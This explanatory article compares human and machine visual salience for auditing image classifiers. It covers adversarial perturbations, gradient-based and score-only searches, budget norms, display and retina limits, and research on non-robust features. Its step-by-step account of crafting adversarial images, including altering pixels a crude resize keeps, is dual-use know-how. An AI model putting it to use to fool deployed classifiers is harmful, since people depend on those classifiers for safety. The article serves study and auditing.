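# How human and machine visual salience differ, and what that means for auditing vision models

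## What salience means for a person and for an image classifier

An image classifier turns an array of pixel values into scores over a fixed list of labels. Its label usually agrees with the one a person would give, but a barely visible alteration can change it. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) describe a photograph of a vase of flowers that a neural network labels correctly. After a faint, random-looking pattern is added across the whole picture, the network labels it "cat" with high confidence, though a person still sees a vase. Such a change can work even if no pixel value moves by more than 2 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

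Vision scientists call the parts of a scene that stand out to a viewer salient, and engineers use the same word for the parts of an image that drive a model's output. In the vase photograph, the faint pattern determines the model's label but matters very little to the viewer. This difference affects auditors, who check whether a vision model's decisions are correct, stable and based on acceptable grounds, because audits rely on people at several points, and people bring their own sense of what is important in a picture.

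### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Classifiers take a grid of fixed size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four classifiers that take 224 by 224 pixels, so each image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software resizes and crops the photograph to fit, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and normalises them by subtracting an average for each colour channel and dividing by that channel's spread.

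The network then does arithmetic on this list, layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers set by training), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each of 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A final step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1.

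Suppose a classifier has only three labels, and its logits for "vase", "cat" and "truck" are 5, 2 and 1. The softmax gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the answer is "vase". If an alteration lowers the "vase" logit by two and raises the "cat" logit by two, the value for "cat" rises to about 0.71 and the answer becomes "cat". The softmax values always sum to 1 over the three labels, so the classifier gives one of them even when a picture shows something else.

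### How a search finds a perturbation

A perturbation is the change added to an image, pixel by pixel. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman et al., 2023) notes that even a small increase in the red value of one pixel slightly shifts the output probabilities. The gradient lists these effects, with one entry for each number in the image. Each entry gives the direction and rate at which the output changes as that number increases.

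Training uses a gradient too. It works with a loss, a single number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, and it adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. A search for a perturbation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

1. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the image.
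3. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the change has grown beyond the allowed size, pull it back to the nearest change that is allowed.
5. Repeat until the label flips or the steps run out.

This loop is projected gradient descent, which *AdVersarial* (2018), a paper on fooling ad blockers, uses as its standard tool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier done the job in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

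$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* the weights, *x* the image, *y* the correct label and *η* the perturbation. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every number in the image goes up or down by exactly *ε*. One explanation of why this works is essentially that these many tiny changes all push the loss in the same direction.

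This search is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted search, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance (such as "cat") and raises its probability instead. A search can also work without the gradient. Reznik and colleagues look for their test images with an evolutionary method, which tries many candidates, favours the better ones and needs only the classifier's scores. An outside auditor could therefore search a model available only through an online interface, if the interface returns scores.

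### Budgets and what they measure

The perturbation budget, written *ε* (epsilon), is the largest change the search may make. The size of a perturbation is commonly measured by its L-infinity norm or its L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the budgets of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, these are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, the budget is 4/255 in L-infinity. These budgets apply to images with values between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

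To compare the two kinds, suppose each of an image's *D* values changes by the same amount *c*. The L2 norm of the change is then *c*√*D*, so an L2 budget *b* spread evenly over the image allows a change of *b*/√*D* per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 0.5 allows 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 per value, or 2.3 levels.

| Images | Numbers per image | Budget | Change per value, spread evenly | L2 norm of that change |
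|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L-infinity 8/255 | 8 levels | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L2 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | L-infinity 4/255 | 4 levels | 6.09 |

Bunzel calls the L2 budget of 0.5 the weaker of the two threats on CIFAR-10, which fits this arithmetic. But the arithmetic assumes an even spread only to compare the budgets. An L2 budget of 0.5 also lets the search change a single number by 127 levels, half the range, and leave the rest alone, whereas an L-infinity budget of 8 levels never allows any number to change by more than 8. The same L2 budget also allows less change per number as images grow. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet input, 0.5 comes to a third of a level each.

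A perturbation budget is ambiguous unless its scale is given. The famous example from Goodfellow and colleagues has an *ε* of .007, which was one level of an 8-bit image in the number range of GoogLeNet, the network they attacked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same figure would be nearly two levels. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by expressing every budget on the image with values from 0 to 1 and treating normalisation as part of the classifier.

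An adversarial example is an image altered within a small budget, by a search, so that a model changes its answer. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) puts this as a set. For an original image *x*₀ with correct label *y*, the adversarial examples are all images *x* for which

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \operatorname{argmax}_j\, [f(x)]_j \ne y,$$

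where *f*(*x*) is the list of scores and argmax picks the label with the highest one. No viewer appears in the formula. The paper gives the reason: whether two images are visually indistinguishable depends on human perception, which is hard to define rigorously, and so a bound on the norm takes its place.

The norm is a crude substitute for a viewer, and the same paper acknowledges that such distances do not adequately measure perceptual similarity. Brightening every value in a mid-grey picture by 4 levels produces a change with the same L-infinity and L2 norms as raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by 4 in a checkerboard, though the first is a uniform shift and the second is a texture. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel exceeds an 8-level budget along every sharp edge, though hardly anyone would notice the shift.

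Adversarial examples remain a practical problem. The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their original labels. Of the four adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared, Swin-L was the most resistant. It correctly labelled 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255.

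### Two meanings of salience, and the map

In vision science, *Visual Salience* (Itti, 2007) defines salience as the subjective quality that makes some items stand out from their neighbours and grab attention at once. It depends on the surroundings, so a red dot is salient among green dots but not among other red ones. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) contrasts this automatic pull with the deliberate effort of directing attention elsewhere. *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (Borji, Tavakoli and Bylinskii, 2018) distinguishes salience from attention, which also involves the viewer's expectations, and from gaze, which is a movement of the eyes and head.

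For auditing, human salience means what a person notices or relies on when judging an image. This is wider than what first catches the eye, because the person's judgment may rest on something else. In a photograph of a cat, a bright bow may draw the first glance, but the person recognizes the cat by its ears and face. Human salience also varies between people. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) finds that groups of viewers look at much the same places but differ in how long they stay on each.

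Model salience is whatever in an image a model's output depends on, measured by changing the image and seeing how the output changes. It involves only a function and its inputs, not a glance or a feeling. The result can depend on which change one makes. Suppose a photograph shows two identical vases side by side. Painting over the left one may hardly change the score for "vase", because the right one remains. Painting over everything except the left one may also leave the score high. If so, the left vase appears unimportant under the first test but sufficient under the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and lists them among several non-equivalent ways to check whether an explanation fits the model.

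A saliency map, or attribution map, is an image computed from a model to mark the pixels thought to matter for its output. One simple method takes the gradient of a label's score with respect to each pixel and colours the pixel by the gradient's size. (Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a map of where people are likely to look, and the saliency models that Sirotkina tests produce maps of that kind.) An attribution map only estimates model salience, and it can be wrong. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a proof that, under very general assumptions, a large positive attribution from the classical methods does not establish that the feature matters to the prediction.

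### Sensitivity and invariance

An observer, whether a person or a model, is sensitive to a change in an image if the change alters its judgement, and invariant to the change if its judgement or internal response stays the same. Recognition needs both sensitivity and invariance, because a classifier has to give the same label to a vase in shade and a vase in sunlight, but different labels to a vase and a jug. It is therefore useful to ask whether a classifier is sensitive and invariant to the same changes as a person.

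The sensitivities of a person and a model can differ in two ways. A model may be sensitive where a person is invariant, as with the vase that becomes a "cat". Goodfellow and colleagues give a reason to count this as an error regardless of what people see. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than one level, so a classifier has no good reason to respond differently when every change is smaller than one level. A model may also be invariant where a person is sensitive. A model metamer is an image synthesised to produce nearly the same internal activations in a model as another image, but the two need not look alike to a person.

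The usual robustness test can reveal only the first kind of mismatch, because it looks for small changes to a photograph that change the model's label. A search for metamers instead holds the model's response fixed without limiting how much the image changes. A model could therefore pass every robustness test with a budget of 4/255 and still respond in the same way to a photograph of a vase and a field of coloured blotches.

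### Four jobs for a person in an audit

In an audit, people give the correct labels, judge whether a change is visible or matters, judge the model's explanations, and review individual outputs.

Accuracy can only be measured against a correct label. In the formula for adversarial examples, the label *y* is normally a human judgement. So is the assumption that *y* still holds after the image is altered, which no norm can check. Reznik and colleagues work with images that have no label, which they generate by computer, searching for ones that two classifiers label differently. They ask ten people to choose between the two labels for each image and score the classifiers against those choices. To measure how far people agree, they compare each person's choice with the majority choice of the others.

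The visibility of a change to an image is separate from its importance, though a small perturbation budget is meant to limit both. Veerabadran and colleagues note that an L-infinity limit does not stop people from detecting a change, but with a suitable *ε* it leaves most of the evidence for the original category in place. Grain across the photograph of the vase may be easy to see but irrelevant to what the photograph shows, while a few dark pixels that close the loops of a handwritten 3 turn it into an 8.

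Judging an explanation also means asking whether it gives a good reason for the label and whether the model relied on that reason. People are well placed to answer only the first question. Shown a saliency map that marks the table under a vase, a person can say that the table is a poor reason for the label "vase", but not whether the model relied on it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) holds that a map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others, and that looking at the map is not enough to establish this. An odd-looking map may be accurate and reveal a bad model, or it may misrepresent a sound one. Numerical checks do not settle the question either, since they can rank the same explanations differently, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses.

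The last and most familiar job is to look at an image with the model's label and accept or overrule the label. A reviewer who sees the altered vase labeled "cat" can catch the mistake without knowing anything about gradients. This works only if the reviewer can tell the right answer from the image, and it checks only that image. A reviewer will also accept a correct label that the model based on the table, or one that is unstable. Accepting "vase" for the original photograph doesn't show the reviewer how few levels of change would turn the label into "cat".

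## In what sense a person and a model receive the same image

A reviewer checking the classifier's label on the vase photograph starts from the same file the classifier did. Software converts the file into an array of numbers for the classifier, while a screen converts it into light for the reviewer, and each conversion loses information that the other keeps. If the reviewer disagrees with the label, the cause may be a difference in the information the reviewer and classifier received or in how they processed it.

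### From the file to the array

Software first decodes the file into pixel values, and the next steps can discard much of the picture. One common procedure for ImageNet classifiers shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224. A 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph shrinks to 341 by 256, and the crop keeps about 57% of that area. Anything near the left or right edge is lost, and each remaining pixel represents about 137 pixels of the original file.

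Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, describe a classifier's usual input as a static rectangular grid with the same resolution everywhere, so a corner pixel is as sharp as a central one. Software also stores each value as a decimal number, so the classifier can process a change of a third of a level, which a screen with 256 levels per colour cannot display. The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that some perturbations are too small to flip a single bit on such a screen, so they are physically absent from what the viewer looks at. Sources differ on whether the famous example from Goodfellow and colleagues is this small. Goodfellow and colleagues put their change at one level, while Elsayed and colleagues describe it as smaller than that and impossible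 to save in an ordinary 8-bit file.

A person who inspects the file may therefore not be seeing the array that the model classified. Researchers often add the perturbation after shrinking the image, so the original file does not contain it. An attacker can also alter the original file before it is shrunk. Some crude shrinking methods keep one pixel from each block and drop the others. An attacker who alters only the pixels that are kept, fewer than 1 in 100 here, controls the whole array, while the full-size photograph looks faintly speckled.

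An auditor can guard against both by saving the array, undoing the normalisation and enlarging the result on a screen. Changes smaller than half a level still disappear when the software rounds the values for display, so to see them the auditor has to subtract the original array and multiply the difference.

### From the file to the eye

On a typical screen, the light emitted rises roughly as the pixel value to the power 2.2, and a step of two pixel levels changes the light by a larger proportion in a shadow than in a bright sky. The picture's size at the eye depends on the viewer's distance. Vision scientists measure this size as visual angle, the angle between the lines from the eye to two opposite edges of the picture.

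The eye's optics blur the finest detail, and the retina samples the remaining detail unevenly. Firestone describes human vision as sharp and coloured at the fovea, the small centre of the retina, but blurry and nearly colour-blind further out. Elsayed and colleagues put the sharp region at about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, with resolution falling steadily beyond it. People rarely notice this. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) demonstrate it with a photograph that lacks fine detail in areas away from a red backpack. A viewer who keeps looking at the backpack from the right distance should not notice the loss.

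People make up for blurry peripheral vision by moving their eyes several times a second, so what they take in depends on where they look and for how long, as well as on their equipment. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) warn that participants in online studies have different screens and browsers, which matters most for small or blurry images. They advise researchers to ask about the equipment or set requirements for it.

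### Which limit hides a small change

Elsayed and colleagues seated 38 people 61 cm from a monitor and showed them photographs 15.24 cm square. Half the width is 7.62 cm, so each photograph spanned 2 × arctan(7.62/61) = 14.2 degrees. We need the number of pixels per degree to compare this with what the eye can resolve. If each photograph had 224 pixels a side, like the inputs of the classifiers in the previous section, it had 224/14.2, or about 16 pixels per degree. At 299 pixels a side, the usual input size for some of the networks in the experiment, it had about 21.

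Ashraf and colleagues measured the finest detail that people can see on a screen. *How many pixels can the human eye actually see?* (Sharma, 2025) reports limits of up to 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. These limits vary between people, and the University of Cambridge suggests that designers could use the results to build displays for 95% of people rather than for the average observer.

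At 16 pixels per degree, each pixel is about six times as wide as the finest black-and-white detail the eye can make out. The viewer would have to move back to about 3.7 m before the pixels became too small to resolve. So limited acuity at the centre of gaze does not prevent the viewer from seeing a pixel-by-pixel perturbation in this set-up.

Participants may have missed fine perturbations away from the centre of the photograph, since Elsayed and colleagues note that the eye could not detect them in the periphery. The participants fixed their eyes on a cross in the middle of the screen, and the photograph then appeared for 63 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement. The central 5 degrees cover a circle 5.3 cm across, about a tenth of the photograph, and the corners lie 10 degrees from the centre. But an auditor without a time limit can look at each corner in turn, so this restriction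 mostly applies to the experiment.

The contrast of a pattern that alternates between a lighter and a darker value is the difference between the two amounts of light divided by their sum. The table gives the contrast of checkerboards made by alternately raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by the same number of levels. The values are for a dark room and a screen whose light output is exactly proportional to pixel value raised to the power 2.2.

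| Change, up and down | Contrast on mid-grey (128) | Contrast on dark grey (40) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 3.4% | 11% |
| 8 levels | 14% | 42% |
| 32 levels | 51% | 98% |

In good conditions, people can detect regular stripes on a plain background at a contrast of roughly 1%. The threshold is higher for finer patterns, shorter glimpses and busier surroundings. A 2-level checkerboard is probably slightly above the threshold on a plain grey wall and below it in fur or foliage, where the photograph's texture masks it. Low contrast hides a small perturbation like this one, but not reliably, because the threshold varies across the picture.

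Elsayed and colleagues used a budget of 32 levels because they wanted people to be able to notice the change. They observed that their perturbations made use of dark regions, where a small change can look larger. This fits the right-hand column, since they had rescaled the photographs' pixel values to run from 40 to 215.

An artificial retina in front of the ten networks makes their input more like the viewer's. For each point in the photograph, this layer calculates the angle from the centre of gaze, using the picture's size and the viewer's distance. It then blurs the point to match the eye's resolution at that angle, as estimated from measurements on macaques. The search for a perturbation runs through this blur, so it can't rely on detail that the viewer would lose. But the layer has no contrast threshold, so the networks would still respond to a 2-level change in a broad patch.

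### Labels, experience and instructions

A person and a model with the same evidence can still be answering different questions. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which many people could not identify. Elsayed and colleagues merged some of the labels into six groups (dog, cat, spider, snake, broccoli and cabbage) and asked participants to choose between two of them. For the classifiers, they added up the probabilities of the ImageNet labels in each group.

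Merging labels can change an audit's result. Suppose a classifier gives 0.40 to "tabby", 0.30 to "Chesapeake Bay retriever" and 0.25 to "Labrador retriever". Its top label is a cat, but the two dogs together have 0.55. If a person says "dog", an audit based on the top label records an error, while one based on the merged scores records agreement.

Instructions matter as well. Firestone imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one of whom says "man" and the other "marble". They may see the statue the same way, and each might have given the other's answer second. A classifier ranks all its labels for every image, whereas experimenters usually ask people for a single answer.

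A person also draws on past visual experience when looking at an image. Cowley and colleagues give the example of a driver who expects pedestrians in certain places because of street signs, which a pedestrian detector cannot read. The driver can also get distracted, and people, unlike algorithms, tire over many trials.

### Performance and competence

Firestone clarifies these differences using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when someone prompts it to use that knowledge. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence may know the grammar but have run out of working memory.

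Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. This suggests that they expect objects to fall but have poor control of their hands. The distinction can also support a claim that two minds differ. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that he lacked the capacity for it.

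Firestone wants the same care when a classifier gives an answer that no person would. He suggests giving the machine human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their artificial retina. The resulting perturbations swayed people who saw the images briefly, which he takes as a sign that part of the apparent gap between people and machines came from the eye rather than the processing behind it.

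He also suggests testing humans under the same limits as machines. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but a classifier limited to ImageNet labels cannot answer "a swirl with some bars". Zhou and Firestone (2019) made people choose from the classifier's labels, and people agreed with the classifier more often than chance. This shows that people can find the same label the least bad option, but not that they would have called the pattern a crossword puzzle without being given the labels.

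Identical treatment is sometimes unfair, and one recommendation for those cases is to give the person and the model each a version of the task that suits them. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Human accuracy dropped suddenly at the last step, by 0.71 on average, a drop known as the "recognition gap". On the same crops the gap for computer vision algorithms was only 0.14, and Ullman's team concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack.

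But people had selected those crops. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a network, BagNet-33, to select the crops instead, repeatedly keeping the one that it recognised best. The network's gap was 0.99. They measured it on the network's probability for the correct label, so it is not strictly comparable with the human gap, but a network can clearly show the same sharp drop.

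The network still needed different crops from those people needed. Firestone considers this the less important difference because his subject is the kind of processing. For an auditor it may be the more important one, because a fragment that is enough for the classifier may be unrecognisable to the reviewer who has to judge whether it was a good reason for the classification.

### Asking people in a sensitive way

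The way an experimenter questions people can also hide what they know. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue this using distorted speech. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so that a speech-recognition system still understood them but no listener could write them down, and had concluded that people heard only noise.

Lepori and Firestone called transcription an insensitive test and ran five experiments with easier questions, recruiting 100 people online for each. In one, they played each of 54 distorted phrases forwards and backwards and asked which version contained English. The two versions match in length, loudness and pitch, so listeners had to pick up something of the speech itself to answer correctly. In others, people had to finish a familiar phrase or solve a simple sum heard only in distorted form. People succeeded in all five experiments, though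 they could not easily transcribe the clips.

Something similar may hold for images. A reviewer who reports nothing odd about a perturbed photograph might still pick it out when it appears beside the original, so "I see no difference" is weak evidence that the reviewer cannot see one. But working reviewers seldom have the original beside them. Lepori and Firestone argue that partial knowledge can still be useful, since a phone's owner who merely suspects a hidden command could switch the phone off. The owner would have to suspect it without anyone asking, though.

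### Five checks for a comparison

Funke and colleagues turn such lessons into a checklist for anyone who compares human and machine vision:

1. Isolate the property of interest. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a difference in behaviour rarely points to one cause.
2. Align the conditions, including the time allowed and prior experience, and state the differences that remain.
3. Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms. If one method solves a task, the other system may still use a different method.
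4. Test whether the mechanism generalises to other images and tasks.
5. Resist human bias, which means not assuming that a system that gets the right answers gets them the human way.

Their experiment on closed outlines illustrates the last point. They drew black lines on grey and asked whether the main figure was closed. People were right 88% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image network that they trained for the task, scored 99.95%. But the network's accuracy fell to nearly chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines, which they expected people to handle easily. Its high score therefore does not show that it had learned what a closed outline is.

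They then trained BagNet-33, which bases its decision on patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow a whole outline. It still reached almost 90% accuracy because of a flaw in the images. Every distracting line had segments at least 32 pixels long, so a short segment with a loose end showed that the figure was open. ResNet-50 seems to have relied on something else, because it correctly classified some images that BagNet-33 got wrong. The flaw was unintentional, and a person looking through the images would probably not have thought of it.

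The checklist also casts doubt on a result that Firestone presents as a deep difference between people and networks. Kim and colleagues (2018) found that networks stayed near chance when they judged whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, the best network was not significantly above chance even after a million training examples. Firestone reasoned that neither eyesight nor label lists could explain this. But Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with 28,000 images, and it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems of the same test. Firestone knew an early version of their paper, and in a footnote he attributes its solution to inefficient brute force.

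Much of the difference in the earlier study came from the size and training of its networks, which had at most six layers. When trained on only 1,000 images, the ResNet-50 still did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. Funke and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions from that, because people have had years of practice at such judgements before they take the test.

### Whether the cause matters to an auditor

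An auditor could argue that the cause of an error does not matter. If a car's classifier misreads an altered road sign, the car is just as dangerous whether the cause is a perturbation too faint to see, a poor list of labels or the network's way of representing signs. On this view, an audit should test the classifier as installed, with its real resizing step and labels, and score what it does. This does not conflict with Firestone's position, because he asks whether people and machines process images alike and sets aside the engineering goal of building such systems. Lepori and Firestone also treat attacks in applied settings as a practical concern, separate from the theoretical one.

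That seems right for the classifier. But the same reasoning counts against using fair comparisons as they stand for the people in the audit, because the audit depends on how reviewers do at their own screens, with their own workload. An experiment that offers two labels and frequent breaks may make people look better than they will be on the job, and one that shows each image for 63 milliseconds may make them look worse. Checking hundreds of labels in a row is also tiring. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to remove unnecessary fatigue from most comparisons, but to keep it when the question is whether algorithms do better on tiring work.

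The cause matters when the auditor has to decide what to change. If reviewers miss an alteration because the picture is too small, they need a larger picture. If the alteration is a third of a level, enlarging the picture won't help, and the check has to be numerical. If the list has no suitable label, even a better reviewer can only report that, and someone has to extend the list.

Knowing the cause also helps the auditor predict behaviour on untested images. The network that scored 99.95% on closed outlines would have passed any audit that used the original line width.

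### What is the same and what is not

The person and the model receive the same file, which a checksum can confirm. They receive the same scene in a looser sense. The picture on the person's screen and the array given to the model come from one photograph, but they show the same scene only if the crop keeps the part that matters and the picture includes any perturbation. An auditor can make sure of this by displaying the saved array.

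A person and a classifier base their decisions on different information. In the vase example, a change of at most 2 levels is enough to decide the classifier's label. The person sees the picture most sharply where they look, cannot detect much of that change because its contrast is too low, and draws on a lifetime's experience of vases. They can say whether the scene shows a vase, but not whether the classifier's label also depends on values their eyes did not register.

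## Theory of why tiny changes can matter to a classifier

Researchers disagree about why such a faint change can turn the classifier's "vase" into "cat". If the classifier is responding to meaningless patterns, the viewer is right and the classifier is faulty. If it is instead responding to real evidence that people miss, an auditor can still rely on the viewer to judge the label, but not to judge the classifier's reasons.

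### Many small pushes in one direction

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier's score is linear, so that it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. For weights *w*, an image *x* and a perturbation *η*, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + \sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

The perturbation therefore adds the same amount to the score of every image. Under an L-infinity budget, each *η*ᵢ must lie between −*ε* and *ε*. The product *w*ᵢ*η*ᵢ is largest when *η*ᵢ equals *ε* for a positive weight and −*ε* for a negative one, and it then equals *ε*|*w*ᵢ|. The worst perturbation is *ε* sign(*w*), and it moves the score by

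$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

An ImageNet input has *D* = 150,528 values. If every weight has the same magnitude *m*, the worst perturbation that changes each value by *ε* moves the score by *εmD*. If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by *ε*, most of the effects cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) movement is only *εm*√*D*. The worst perturbation therefore moves the score √*D*, or about 388, times as far as the random one, though both change every value by the same amount.

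In the example from the first section, "vase" led "cat" by 5 to 2. Suppose the score is that lead of 3, and each weight has a magnitude of 0.003 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The aligned perturbation changes each value by two levels, or 0.0078, and cuts the lead by 3.5, so "cat" wins. A random perturbation of the same size typically shifts the lead by 0.009. To match the aligned perturbation, random noise would have to change each value by about 776 levels, three times the range of an 8-bit image.

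The ratio of 388 is the largest possible for a linear score of this size. In general, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It falls to 1 if only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, and is about 310 if the weights are drawn from a bell curve.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of unaltered digits wrong. When they shifted each of the 784 pixel values by a quarter of the range from blank to ink, in a direction set by the sign of that pixel's weight, it got 99% wrong. People can still read the altered digits, and the perturbation doesn't look related to 3s or 7s.

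Training a network on random noise of the same size barely helped. Its error rate on adversarial digits was 86.2%, against 89.4% without the noise training. This fits the arithmetic, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Adversarial training brought the error rate of a network of the same kind down to 17.9%.

The linear account may also explain why one perturbation often fools several models. Models that learn the same task may end up with similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with the others'. When digits altered to fool a deep network also fooled a simple linear classifier, the two models gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

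### What the linear picture leaves out

Modern networks are linear only in patches. Within a small region of possible images, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum, and the weights change at the region's border. The linear account assumes that a photograph and its adversarial version share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this and finds that they do not. The path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the assumption as stated, but the effects of small changes can still add up across borders if the weights on each side are similar. Goodfellow and colleagues said that their linear hypothesis did not explain every mistake, or every mistake that carries over from one model to another.

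A more serious gap is that the ratio of 388 compares the effects of two perturbations without establishing whether the larger effect is enough to change a label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a task where the images are all black or all white, with values near −1 or +1 and a little pixel noise. A classifier that averages the pixels gives every value the same weight, so an aligned perturbation moves its score much further than a random one. Yet no perturbation below 0.9 per value can fool it, because the two classes are so far apart.

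A tiny change to an image can alter a linear classifier's label only if it can shift the image's score past the point where the label changes. This argument takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training would put weight on patterns that a tiny change can reverse.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that training does so because the patterns help. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label *y* is +1 or −1, say vase or cat. A feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above 0, if on average it agrees with the label by at least that much:

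$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is *γ*-robustly useful if it still agrees by at least *γ* after an adversary has done its worst to each image, within a set Δ of allowed perturbations:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with a clearly positive *ρ* but fails the second for every *γ* of zero or more. By the earlier derivation, a linear feature's worst-case usefulness under an L-infinity budget of *ε* is its usefulness minus *ε* times the sum of its absolute weights, ignoring the limits of the pixel range.

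Suppose one feature responds to the outline of a vase and has a usefulness of 0.8. The worst perturbation lowers this by 0.1, to 0.7. Another feature responds to a faint texture across the whole picture and has a usefulness of 0.3. The worst perturbation lowers this by 1.5, to −1.2, so the feature now points to "cat". Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier will use both features.

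Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but their formal definition requires only that the features correlate with the correct label and that perturbations within the allowed set Δ can reverse that correlation. A texture could therefore be visible to people on a plain wall and still be non-robust.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, to a person, the labels are wrong:

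1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Search for a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the target label.
4. Store the altered image with the target label. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
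5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It did much better, as Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
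|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test, although its numbers are lower. With random targets, the search can very slightly strengthen visible features that match the new label, and a network might learn from those. Gabriel Goh showed in a reply to the paper that this leakage can happen. Under the fixed rule, all the dog pictures share one wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would get the test photographs wrong. The 43.7% score means the network learned a good deal from something else.

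They also ran the experiment in the other direction. Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network responded almost as it did to a given training image, then stored the result with the training image's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, not the training method.

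Another critic, Eric Wallace, attributed the result to distillation, in which one network passes on what it has learned to another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that description but deny that it is an objection. They argue that the first network could pass on something that works on new photographs only if its perturbations altered patterns that really predict the labels.

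### The same test on biomedical images

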